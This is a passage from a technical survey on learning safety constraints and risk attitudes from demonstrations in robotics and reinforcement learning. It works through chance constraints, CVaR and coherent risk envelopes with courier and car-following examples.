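2. For each task, train a policy that maximises that task's reward under the current candidate.
3. Choose the candidate that best separates these policies from the demonstrators, adding up the differences over all tasks.
4. Repeat, and keep the candidate that does best on held-out data.

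A rule against every street the courier didn't use on Monday fails at the first step if Tuesday's customer lives on one of them, while a rule against all ledges fails only if some delivery crosses another ledge.

Identifying the constraint completely would take far more tasks. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the learner needs as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must restrict every one of them. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 such policies. The researchers consider this unrealistic and prove the weaker result that, if tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, enough of them will yield a constraint that is nearly as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators' on an average new task.

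The tests used a simulated four-legged robot. With a single task, the learner recovered the true speed limit or boundary line when restricted to linear functions of the relevant variable. In a maze with ten goals, it had to infer the walls without ever interacting with the real maze. From demonstrations for one goal, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed, but a single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

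Kim and colleagues also report much more accurate boundaries than the method of Chou and colleagues, with an error of 0.000 rather than 0.311 for the position constraint. But they compared against a modified version of that method. They replaced its hit-and-run sampling with reinforcement learning, because the sampling was impractical for a robot with 30 state variables and more than 1,000 time steps, and replaced its integer program with a regression. The comparison therefore mainly supports repeating the inference against new policies instead of doing it once.

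Adding more tasks will not help the learner recognise a safety margin as caution if the demonstrator keeps that margin in all of them. If the courier stays two metres from the edge on the way to ten different customers, the learner will treat the two-metre strip as forbidden, like a wall of the maze. It would drop that prohibition only if the courier entered the strip on a delivery that made the risk worth taking.

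The single-task version accommodates occasional lapses more easily, because it sets the limit at the demonstrator's own average violation. A courier who takes the ledge on 3% of days would then seem to have a rule that allows this. Liu and colleagues would call this rule a soft constraint, because the limit is above the lowest cost that any trajectory can achieve.

### Acting safely without naming the constraint

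Papadopoulos and Vouros introduced SafeQIL in February 2026 in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. SafeQIL changes the learner's Q-values (estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state) without inferring a constraint.

A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the learner mostly receives the ordinary task reward. In unfamiliar states, it mostly receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of that probability, which is −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The algorithm also discourages Q-values above an estimate taken from a matched demonstration when the state is unfamiliar. The learner can still pass through unfamiliar states, but it gains by returning to familiar ones.

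Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and compared SafeQIL with several alternatives, including a standard algorithm that ignores safety. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average safety cost.

| Task | SafeQIL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among hazards | 5.3; 34 | 27.5; 49 | 11.4; 0 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 27.1; 29 | 58.8; 392 | 24.3; 0 |
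| Pressing buttons | −3.8; 70 | 19.5; 299 | 14.1; 0 |
| Pushing a box | −0.6; 57 | 1.5; 245 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92%, but its reward was negative on the last two tasks. The human demonstrators incurred no safety cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. On the circling task, an earlier method that does infer a constraint had a safety cost of 5 and earned almost the same reward as SafeQIL.

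SafeQIL would treat both the courier's margin and a safe street the courier never needed as unfamiliar. This avoids falsely attributing a rule to the courier, but the learner will still tend to avoid both places.

### Imagined alternatives instead of unsafe data

Many methods for learning a constraint require trying unsafe behaviour, or at least having records of it. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to learn the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Like Chou and colleagues in 2018, they infer it from better alternatives that the demonstrators did not take.

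They first train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state. They then take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, add random noise to the actions, and predict the resulting trajectory with the network. If this trajectory earns more reward than the original, counting the estimated value of the final state, they label it infeasible. A second network learns the constraint from these predicted trajectories, called counterfactuals, and from the demonstrations. The demonstrations must satisfy the constraint and approximately meet the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions.

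Both sources of evidence were necessary. On five simulated robots, a network trained only on counterfactuals rejected every transition in a test set, including the safe ones. One trained only on the optimality conditions accepted too many on four of the five robots. A network trained on both accepted a share much closer to the true share of safe transitions.

In four mazes, the learned forbidden region overlapped the true one by 71% on average, compared with 43% for an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe data. Overlap is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. On the five robots, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with the earlier method, but the reward was also lower on three of them. The researchers still used the mixed data to train the final policies, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

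When the form of the constraint is known, one demonstration can be enough to recover it. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding a sphere, a version of the method without counterfactuals recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly. But if a cautious pilot had flown the best path that stayed two units further out, the method would have counted that margin as part of the obstacle and recovered a squared radius of 100, with an equally good fit.

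Zhang and colleagues prove that a counterfactual that earns more reward than the demonstration must break the constraint, provided that the predictions are exact and the demonstrator earns the most reward the constraint allows. In their tests, at least 92% of the selected counterfactuals contained a real violation. However, those demonstrators had real constraints, while a risk-averse demonstrator gives up reward without having one. The courier's data also contain no ledge trips or falls, so the prediction network has no examples to learn from that show the ledge is dangerous. If it predicts a safe crossing, the imagined ledge trip reaches the customer in 10 minutes, earns more reward than the demonstration, and is labeled "infeasible".

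## Fitting a chance constraint and its violation probability

A prohibition applies to all risks alike, while a chance constraint allows risks up to a limit ψ. If ψ is 5%, a courier would cross a ledge where one trip in fifty ends in a fall, but not one where half do. To fit this explanation, the learner has to infer which outcome the courier limits and the value of ψ. Inferring the outcome is much like inferring a prohibition, but inferring ψ is harder because demonstrations usually narrow it only to a range.

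### A limit on each step

McPherson and colleagues write the limit as

P(next state = x | current state, action) ≤ ψ(x)

for every dangerous state x. Setting ψ(x) = 1 removes the limit. The model can also forbid actions outright. Those bans need no probability, because the demonstrator chooses actions directly.

The limit applies to each dangerous state separately, so its effect depends on how finely the learner divides the map. If ψ = 0.01 and the map has one state for the foot of the drop, the ledge's 2% risk exceeds the limit. If the map instead divides that area into four equally likely landing states, each has a probability of 0.5%, so the courier is allowed to take the ledge even though the total risk of a fall is still 2%.

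When positions are continuous, the probability of landing on any exact point is zero, so a constraint has to cover a region. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* trains a network to predict which trips an unconstrained agent would make, then simulates trips from it to estimate how often such an agent would break each candidate constraint.

### Scoring a candidate

Scobee and Sastry apply the Boltzmann model to complete trips. When outcomes depend on chance, this in effect lets the courier choose the outcome as well as the path. A ledge trip without a fall takes only 10 minutes. If each minute lowers the exponent by 0.5 and each trip is also weighted by the chance of its outcome, the courier would take the long path just 12% of the time.

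McPherson and colleagues use a maximum-causal-entropy model, in which each choice depends only on what has already happened. It works backwards from the end of the task:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[V(x′)]

V(x) = ln Σ exp Q(x, a), summed over the allowed actions

P(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a) − V(x))

r is the reward for taking action a in state x, and x′ is the next state. Q is the value of an action and V the value of a state, allowing for noisy choices later. At the depot, Q is −6 for the ledge (12 expected minutes times 0.5) and −7 for the long path, so V is −5.69. The courier takes the long path with probability exp(−7 + 5.69), or 27%, as in the earlier Boltzmann example.

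A constraint that rules out the ledge removes it from the sum. V falls to −7, and the probability of the long path rises to 100%. The ratio F measures this change at the start of the task:

F = exp(V with the candidate constraint − V without it)

For the ledge, F is 0.27, so each long-path trip becomes 1/F ≈ 3.7 times as likely, and ten such trips together become about 500,000 times as likely. From the candidates that no demonstration breaks, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest F, adds it to the baseline, and repeats, as in Scobee and Sastry's greedy search.

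Solving the decision problem again for every candidate would be slow. McPherson and colleagues prove that the learner can compute F in the same backward pass that solves the baseline problem. F is 1 at the end of the task, and at each earlier step

F(x) = Σ P₀(a | x) × Φ(a, x) × exp(E[ln F(x′)])

P₀ is the baseline probability of each action, and Φ is 1 if the candidate allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. At the depot, the sum of P₀ × Φ over the actions is 0.73 × 0 + 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. One pass can score all the candidates, and the computational complexity is reportedly the same as the deterministic method's.

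F averages over next states, so with few demonstrations, the candidate with the smallest F may not be the one that makes the actual data most likely. Suppose there is an even chance each morning that the customer lives in the next street, away from any ledge. F at the start of the day is then the geometric mean of 0.27 and 1, which is 0.52. The constraint makes a detour around the ledge 3.7 times as likely, but a trip to the next street no more likely. McPherson and colleagues instead treat the geometric mean of these two factors, 1/F = 1.9, as the factor by which every demonstration's likelihood rises.

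### Why the estimate is the strictest limit

Lowering ψ can only remove actions. If no demonstration includes the removed actions, F cannot rise and the average likelihood cannot fall. McPherson and colleagues therefore set ψ(x) to the lowest value the demonstrations allow, which is the largest probability of reaching x that the expert accepted in any demonstrated step.

They also add a floor, because a very low ψ(x) could leave some state with no allowed actions. For each state that could lead to x, they find the action least likely to reach x, and the floor is the largest of these probabilities:

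ψ(x) = max(largest accepted probability of reaching x, floor)

The courier's long path carries no risk of a fall, so the largest accepted probability is zero. The floor is also zero, because a safe action is available at the depot. The method therefore returns ψ = 0, which prohibits any risk of falling, even if the courier would tolerate a 1.9% risk.

If the courier takes the ledge once, the estimate jumps to 0.02, whether or not there was a fall, because the rule uses the known probability of a fall and not the outcome. A single careless ledge trip in a thousand therefore raises ψ enough to allow the ledge every day.

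Ten trips along the long path are strong evidence that ψ is below 0.02, since they are about 500,000 times as likely if ψ is below 0.02 as if it is above. But every value in that range fits the trips equally well, so they can't narrow ψ any further. Liu and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that infer a distribution over forbidden states instead of a single answer. A learner that did this for ψ, starting from a uniform prior, would spread nearly all the probability evenly between 0 and 0.02, with a mean of about 0.01. Reporting zero is a cautious choice for a robot that will act on the estimate, but it is a poor measure of how much risk the courier tolerates.

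Narrowing the range requires observing choices at other levels of risk. If the courier accepted a ledge with a 0.5% risk, the bottom of the range would rise to 0.005. If the courier repeatedly refused a ledge with a 1% risk that was faster on average, the top would fall to 0.01.

The floor can also change which constraint the learner finds. Suppose the map has a separate state for standing on the ledge, and every way off it carries a 2% risk of a fall. The floor for falls is now 0.02, so a limit on falls can't keep the courier off the ledge. But the ledge itself is now a candidate constraint with a floor of zero, and forbidding it gives the same F of 0.27 as before. Adding the ledge state therefore changes the inferred rule from "never risk a fall" to "never step on the ledge".

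This rule would also assign ψ = 0 to a risk-averse courier who considers the ledge as bad as a 30-minute path. If that courier later takes the ledge because the safe path now takes 35 minutes, ψ has to rise to 0.02. The constraint then can't explain the earlier detours, so the model treats each one as a noisy choice with a 27% probability.

### What the gridworld test measured

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations. The demonstrator crossed a grid by moving in any of eight directions and tried, with some noise, to minimise the distance travelled. Each move had a 10% chance of slipping into one of the other seven directions at random.

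The first three inferred constraints raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. By the fifth step, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints within the area the demonstrations covered. At the sixth, it missed the true constraints outside that area and wrongly marked a constraint on the area's boundary.

The test did not measure how well the method estimates ψ, because the researchers fixed it at 0.25 for all the true and candidate state constraints. Demonstrations on this grid could not have identified the value of ψ anyway. Away from the edges, a move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.9 and each of the other seven neighbours with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014. Every limit ψ from about 0.014 up to, but not including, 0.9 therefore imposes the same rule, that the demonstrator may walk beside a forbidden cell but may not aim for it.

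The estimation rule would have returned 0.014, less than a seventeenth of the true value, for a cell that the demonstrator walked past but never aimed for. This test supports McPherson and colleagues' conclusion that their algorithm learns experts' constraints, but not their conclusion that it also learns experts' risk tolerances.

### Counting violations

A learner without a model of the dynamics can count bad outcomes instead. If each task has an independent violation probability p, the chance of no violations in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

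p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a courier has no falls in 100 trips, the violation probability is below about 3% per trip, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trips without a fall. A single fall in 100 trips would raise the bound to 4.7%.

A hundred trips is too few to detect the ledge's danger reliably, because a courier who took the ledge on every trip would still have a 13% chance of never falling.

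More importantly, the bound applies to how often the courier falls, and the courier might tolerate a much higher rate. Someone with a 5% limit who works on safe streets may never fall. If the courier obeys a limit on the chance of a fall per task, the violation rate can't exceed that limit, so evidence of a high rate shows that the limit is high. A low rate is compatible with any limit, so only refusals can show that the limit is low.

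With McPherson and colleagues' rule, the learner can infer more from a single ledge trip because it is given the ledge's 2% risk in advance. But someone has to measure that risk, and estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 crossings.

Counting violations also requires a complete record of the runs. In the simulated tests for *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed earlier work by training an expert under the true constraints and keeping only its runs without violations. Data filtered this way always show a violation rate of zero, even if the expert violated a constraint in one run in three. The filtering is less of a problem for a learner that knows the transition probabilities, because a ledge trip that ended safely still shows that the courier accepted the 2% risk.

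### Limits per step and limits per task

If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. To keep the risk for the whole task at 1%, the risk at each step could be only about 0.02%. In McPherson and colleagues' grid, a demonstrator who spends 20 steps next to a single forbidden cell has a 25% chance of slipping into it at least once. Next to a straight wall of forbidden cells, a slip can reach three of them at each step, and the chance rises to 58%. Both walks satisfy the limit of 0.25 because the limit applies separately to each cell at each step.

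Published violation rates are usually per episode. *ILCL* (2025), which deals with constraints on how events unfold over time, counts an episode as a violation if any step breaks the constraint. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) also measures the probability of a violation per trajectory. Comparing these rates with a per-step ψ requires converting one to the other.

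Per-step and per-task limits can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose a route passes two ledges, each with a 0.6% risk. A per-step limit of 1% allows both. A per-task limit of 1% allows either one but not both, since together they carry a risk of about 1.2%. A courier with the per-task limit would avoid the second ledge after crossing the first, but might cross it after going around the first. This courier's choices at the second ledge would seem inconsistent to a learner that uses only the current state. The rule above would set ψ to 0.006 and treat the detours as noise.

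In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study how to find good policies under a known per-task limit, which requires a trajectory's total discounted cost to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. This depends on the whole trajectory, so a planner can't check it by adding up expected costs. Lu and Yi instead track the remaining budget. The violation probability at each point is then the average of the violation probabilities at the possible next states, after subtracting the cost just incurred from the budget. At the end, it is 1 if the trajectory exceeded the budget and 0 otherwise. A learner could use the same calculation to find the per-task violation probability of a policy it had inferred.

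They also prove that, for problems where each action has few possible results, the number of samples needed to certify a policy close to the limit grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin below the limit. Counting falls is just as demanding, since we would need roughly 25,000 trips to show that a courier who falls on 0.9% of trips stays under a 1% limit.

Many constraint-learning methods avoid this difficulty by limiting the average total cost, as in the soft constraints Liu and colleagues describe. Lu and Yi object that limiting the average doesn't control rare, high-cost failures. For example, a limit of 2 minutes on the average time lost to falls allows either a 50% chance of losing 4 minutes or a 0.02% chance of losing 10,000. The average cost equals the per-task violation probability only if the cost is 1 for a task with a violation and 0 otherwise.

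*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports how random dynamics affect a method that infers an average limit. In a grid, increasing the chance of a slip from 10% to 50% raised the mean squared error of the inferred constraint from 0.02 to 0.08. The paper attributes the increase in error to noisier demonstrations.

### The demonstrator's tolerance and the learner's doubt

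Suppose a learner rates a route as 95% safe. This could mean that 5% of trips end in a fall, or that there is a 5% chance that the route is forbidden. Both give an average of five violations over 100 trips, but a 5% risk of falling on each trip makes at least one fall almost certain, while a 5% chance that the route is forbidden gives a 95% chance of no violations and a 5% chance of 100. More demonstrations can reduce the learner's doubt about the rule, but they don't change the risk of falling from the ledge or how much risk the courier tolerates.

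In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, "chance-constrained" refers to the learner's uncertainty about the constraint. The dynamics are deterministic, and the demonstrators obey a hard constraint. The learner fits a Gaussian process, which estimates the constraint at each point and the uncertainty of that estimate. The planner then accepts a path only if it satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, which was set to 0.9 in the tests. The remaining 10% doesn't measure the demonstrators' risk tolerance, because they accepted no risk.

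The planner calculates the joint probability that every point on the path is allowed, which matters because uncertainty about neighbouring points is correlated. A path of 50 points, each with a 99% chance of being allowed, has a 61% chance of being allowed if the points are independent, but a 99% chance if they are all allowed or forbidden together.

Requiring more certainty before marking a state as safe can cause many safe states to be marked unsafe. In a test with a simulated car, the learned map wrongly marked 1.7% of states as safe and 0.4% as unsafe. When the researchers counted a state as safe only if the estimate cleared the boundary by 2.33 standard deviations, the first error fell to 0.04% but the second rose to 66%. The second error rose because most of the map had few demonstrations, not because of the demonstrators' attitude to risk.

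*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) represents the learner's uncertainty about the constraint as a probability distribution over possible constraints. The method finds every constraint of a given form that would make the demonstrations locally optimal, often an infinite set. The robot plans a path that is safe with a chosen probability under this distribution, then updates the distribution with what it senses along the way.

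Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, and aim to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Their network estimates a distribution over how acceptable a trajectory is, then uses a low percentile of that distribution instead of the mean, such as the 10th percentile for 90% confidence. More demonstrations narrow the distribution, so the constraint can be looser at the same confidence level. On a simulated walking robot, at 80% confidence, the learner earned more reward as the number of demonstrations rose from 100 to 300.

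The confidence level was checked against the violation rate. At 70% confidence, the rate fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots. If the learned policies obey the learned constraints, the guarantee implies an average rate of at most 30% over many repetitions. But a rate below 30% doesn't imply that the guarantee holds. A learner whose constraint was too loose every time would also pass this check if it broke the true constraint on 20% of runs.

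McPherson and colleagues' estimate of ψ can also loosen the constraint as demonstrations accumulate, but it rises only when the expert accepts a larger risk than before. If the courier takes the long path another thousand times, a confidence-based constraint may loosen, while the estimate of ψ stays at zero.

### Limits on CVaR

A limit on CVaR combines a constraint with an attitude to risk. The courier minimises average travel time, but only among routes where the CVaR of some other cost stays at or below c. Let that cost be the minutes lost to falls. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the standard formula

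CVaR(Z) = minimum over t of: t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α

For the ledge at α = 0.1, the minimum is at t = 0, which gives 0.02 × 100 / 0.1 = 20 minutes. A courier with c = 15 therefore avoids the ledge.

The limit CVaR ≤ c implies the chance constraint P(cost > c) ≤ α. If more than a fraction α of outcomes had costs above c, the worst fraction α would all have costs above c, so their mean, the CVaR, would exceed c too. The converse is false. The ledge has only a 2% chance of a cost above 15 minutes, well below the 10% limit, but it still breaks the CVaR limit because the falls have such high costs.

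This courier partly resembles both a risk-averse courier and one with an ordinary chance constraint. If the safe path takes 60 minutes, the CVaR limit still rules out the ledge, whereas a courier who minimises the CVaR of total time would take it. If a fall adds only 50 minutes, the CVaR drops to 10 and the courier takes the ledge, whereas a courier with ψ = 0.01 would still refuse.

The daily detour can't identify the courier's α and c. For any α of at least 0.02, it shows only that α × c is below 2 minutes. If the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the CVaR is p/α when the probability p of a fall is at most α. A limit c below 1 is then exactly a chance constraint with ψ = α × c. For example, α = 0.1 and c = 0.1 give ψ = 0.01. Demonstrations that reveal only a limit on how often falls happen can't determine α and c separately.

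CVaR limits can also apply per step or per task. Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the rewards of individual steps, weighted by how often the policy encounters them, while Xu and Liu apply it to the total discounted cost of a trajectory. If a courier falls and spends 100 ordinary minutes walking back up, the trip has a very high total cost even though no single minute has a high cost.

Xu and Liu argue that human experts are often risk-averse when safety is at stake, so a learner with a risk-neutral constraint can't reproduce the experts' behaviour accurately. Their algorithm alternates between inferring a cost function and finding a policy that keeps the CVaR of the total inferred cost under a limit. It also generates extra trajectories to compensate for limited data. In three grids where 1% of actions were random, it broke the true constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs. An earlier method,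 which limits the average cost and doesn't generate extra trajectories, broke it in 53%, 33% and 63%.

Two further tests gave the learner the true constraints to isolate the effect of how the policy handles risk. On a simulated running robot, a limit on CVaR at α = 0.25 led to fewer violations in most cases than a limit on the average, though it sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward. In a grid, an agent using Xu and Liu's risk-sensitive policy method kept further from forbidden cells than one using a standard method. The courier could be keeping two metres from the drop for the same reason. A learner that allows for stumbles and limits their cost can explain this margin without treating the whole strip as forbidden. But Xu and Liu choose α themselves and infer only the cost function, so their method can't estimate how risk-averse the demonstrator is.

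## Fitting a risk attitude with coherent risk measures

Majumdar and colleagues infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk instead of choosing it in advance. They assume only that it fits a coherent risk measure, not CVaR in particular, and use the demonstrator's choices to narrow down which one. The method can therefore fit many kinds of caution, some of which may come from following a rule, so a good fit is only weak evidence of risk aversion.

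### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four axioms for measuring financial risk. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should generally follow them too. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner put down a deposit ρ(Z) to cover the robot's uncertain costs Z. The axioms describe a sensible deposit:

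- **Monotonicity:** if Z ≤ Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that never costs more than another, in any weather, should not need a larger deposit.
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a. A fixed fee of 5 adds 5 to the deposit.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so it makes no difference whether we count in minutes or seconds.
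- **Subadditivity:** ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no larger deposit than the same two separately, because one may do well when the other does badly.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all four axioms, but some popular measures don't. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of the mean plus the variance. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2 where the first costs 1 and is otherwise the same. The second controller is never better, but its costs are less spread out, so its mean plus variance is 3.44, compared with 3.75 for the first, which violates monotonicity.

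A chance constraint corresponds to value at risk, the lowest loss that outcomes exceed with probability at most α. Value at risk is not subadditive. For example, if α is 1% and each of the two ledges carries a 0.6% risk of a fall, the value at risk of the time lost is zero for either ledge alone. For both together it is 100 minutes, because the chance of a fall rises to about 1.2%. No coherent risk measure describes a courier who judges trips this way, but a learner that assumes one will still try to fit it.

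CVaR averages the value at risk over the whole tail:

CVaR at level α = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_t dt, for t from 0 to α

At α = 0.1, this gives 30 minutes for the ledge, as before. Singh and colleagues use a simpler definition, the mean of all outcomes at or above the value at risk, but they restrict it to continuous costs. On the ledge, the value at risk is 10 minutes and every trip takes at least that long, so the simpler definition would average all the trips and give 12 minutes.

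CVaR is also law invariant, meaning that it assigns the same risk to any two costs with the same distribution. Not all coherent risk measures have this property, and one without it can treat a fall to the left as worse than an equally likely and equally costly fall to the right.

### The risk envelope

As we saw earlier, every coherent risk measure is the worst expected cost over a risk envelope P. The representation theorem also includes the converse, that every risk measure of this form is coherent:

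ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in P

The envelope is a closed, convex set of distributions, so it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Each coherent risk measure has exactly one such envelope, so *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) treats the measure and the envelope as interchangeable. Inferring a coherent risk attitude therefore means inferring its envelope.

With only two outcomes, the shape is an interval. For the ledge and CVaR at α = 0.1, it contains every fall probability from 0 to 20%.

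With three outcomes, the envelope is a region inside a triangle called the probability simplex. Suppose a driver is following a car that may accelerate, keep its speed or brake, each with probability 1/3. Each point in the triangle represents one set of probabilities for these manoeuvres. At each corner, one manoeuvre is certain, and at the centre, all three are equally likely.

The driver has to choose a gap before the leader acts. Suppose the ideal gap is 2 car-lengths if the leader accelerates, 4 if it keeps its speed and 8 if it brakes. The cost is the squared difference between the actual gap and the ideal one. For CVaR, the envelope contains all distributions in which no manoeuvre has more than 1/α times its true probability.

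| CVaR level α | Highest probability allowed | Envelope | Gap chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | Single point at the centre | 4.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | Small upside-down triangle | 4.83 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | Upside-down triangle touching all three sides | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Hexagon | 5 |
| 0.33 or less | 1 | Whole simplex | 5 |

The single point represents a risk-neutral driver, and the whole simplex represents one who always plans for the worst case. Greater risk aversion never makes the driver stay more than 5 car-lengths back, because at that gap the cost would be the same whether the leader accelerated or braked.

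A gap of 6 requires an asymmetric envelope, one that includes distributions with a high probability of braking but none with a high probability of acceleration. CVaR can't produce one here because it is law-invariant and the three manoeuvres are equally likely. A general coherent risk measure can, because its envelope can be any closed convex set of distributions.

### One cut by hand

Majumdar and colleagues start with the whole simplex and use each demonstration to remove part of it. Suppose the learner knows the cost function and sees the driver keep a gap of 6. At that gap, the cost is 16 if the leader accelerates and 4 if it keeps its speed or brakes. Let a, k and b be the probabilities of these three manoeuvres.

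1. The driver chose the gap with the lowest worst-case expected cost. By the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the envelope must contain a distribution that attains this worst case and also makes 6 the best gap on average.
2. With squared costs, the best gap on average is the mean of the ideal gaps. The distribution must therefore satisfy 2a + 4k + 8b = 6.
3. Many distributions satisfy this, and the learner doesn't know which of them is in the envelope. It looks for the one with the highest expected cost, 16a + 4k + 4b. This is a linear program, and its solution is a = 1/3, k = 0 and b = 2/3, with an expected cost of 8.
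4. The driver's worst case at this gap is therefore at most 8. Every distribution in the envelope must satisfy 16a + 4k + 4b ≤ 8, which simplifies to a ≤ 1/3.

The last inequality restricts the envelope to a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line through the triangle. This removes the corner where acceleration is likely, which is 4/9 of the triangle's area. Each new demonstration gives another half-space, and the envelope must lie in their intersection. If the driver had kept a gap of 3, the inequality would have been b ≤ 1/6. A gap of 5 would have ruled out nothing, because it is the best gap for a driver whose envelope is the whole triangle.

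The remaining region already reproduces the demonstration, since its worst expected cost is lowest at a gap of 6. But it also contains distributions that the driver may never have considered, including one in which braking is certain. The method produces an outer bound, so the learner starts by assuming the driver is as cautious as possible and assumes less caution only when a demonstration requires it.

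Similar reasoning applies to the ledge, although a choice between two routes doesn't fit the linear program. The courier's detour shows that the envelope includes a fall probability of at least 4%, because 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 14. More detours would never rule out a fall probability of 100%, but a single ledge trip would lower the upper end of the outer bound to 4%.

This bias affected the first driving study by Majumdar and colleagues, which had ten participants. For one participant, the inferred envelope filled almost the whole simplex, and the average error in predicting the distance to the leader was 11.6, compared with 5.6 for a risk-neutral model. The researchers suggest that the model may have needed more training data for this driver.

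They also point out that the method can't undo a cut. If a driver changes from risk-averse to risk-neutral partway through the demonstrations, the method will still classify the driver as risk-averse.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many optimal demonstrations, the envelope that remains after all the cuts predicts the demonstrator's action exactly in every state of a convex, closed and bounded region, under some conditions. The demonstrations must come arbitrarily close to every state in the region. For each outcome, the cost must be strictly convex in the action and continuous in the state, and the actions that keep the cost below any given level must form a bounded set.

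Strict convexity means the cost curve is bowl-shaped, like the squared costs above, so there is only one best action. The cost curve for a choice between two separate routes doesn't have this shape. Singh and colleagues leave non-convex costs as an open problem, though the final region still contains the true envelope in that case.

The theorem guarantees that the predicted actions are right, but the envelope may still be wrong, because two envelopes may lead to the same actions throughout the region and to different ones elsewhere. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator minimises a coherent risk measure, so accurate predictions don't confirm that assumption.

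In a simulation with ten state variables, five control inputs and three possible disturbances, the outer bound came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that progress can be slower. In one of their runs, the 10th and 29th demonstrations shrank the bound, but the 31st and 47th ruled out only what earlier ones had already ruled out. Their method therefore lets the learner choose which disturbances the demonstrator faces.

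### When the cost weights are unknown

So far, the cost function has been known. When it isn't, Singh and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of features, such as being too close or too far away. They require the weights to add up to one, which they can do because positive homogeneity means that multiplying all costs by the same positive number doesn't change the best action.

The learner can then bound only the products of probabilities and weights. It treats each product as a single unknown, which keeps the program linear. For example, if braking has probability 0.6 and closeness has weight 0.5, their product is 0.3. Adding up the products for braking over all features recovers its probability, 0.6, and adding up the products for closeness over all manoeuvres recovers its weight, 0.5.

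The products have to come from one list of probabilities and one list of weights, but the linear program doesn't enforce this. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether different corners of the final region give similar weights. In a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the estimates clustered near the true weights.

Majumdar and colleagues use another method to separate cost from risk when decisions unfold over time. They divide driving into a "prepare" phase before each of the leader's manoeuvres and a "react" phase after it. In their model, nothing is uncertain during the react phase, so the driver's reactions depend only on the cost weights. The learner estimates the weights from the reactions, then infers the envelope from the preparations. It must also calculate how the driver would have reacted to the manoeuvres that didn't happen, because the demonstrations show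 only one reaction each time.

### Planning over several steps

The first model looked only one manoeuvre ahead. Singh and colleagues extend it to several by applying the risk measure once per stage, starting from the last:

ρ(cost of stage 1 + ρ(cost of stage 2 + …))

Majumdar and Pavone explain that a planner who applies CVaR once to the total cost may reject a plan today that would be acceptable in every state it could lead to tomorrow. Nesting prevents this inconsistency, but they admit that it makes the risk measure harder to interpret.

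Nesting can also make the planner much more cautious. Suppose the courier has to cross two ledges, each with a 2% chance of a fall that loses 100 minutes, and α is 0.02. CVaR applied once to the total adds 102 minutes, because nearly all of the worst 2% of trips include just one fall. The nested version adds 200 minutes, as if the courier were certain to fall from both ledges, although the chance of that is only 1 in 2,500.

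The cutting method doesn't extend easily to this model, because the optimality conditions would include the driver's unobserved plans for every manoeuvre that could have happened but didn't. Singh and colleagues replace it with a likelihood method. They fix the directions of the envelope's sides in advance and estimate only how far each side moves inwards. They also limit the driver to a finite list of possible trajectories, and assume Boltzmann choice among them:

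P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−β × risk-adjusted cost)

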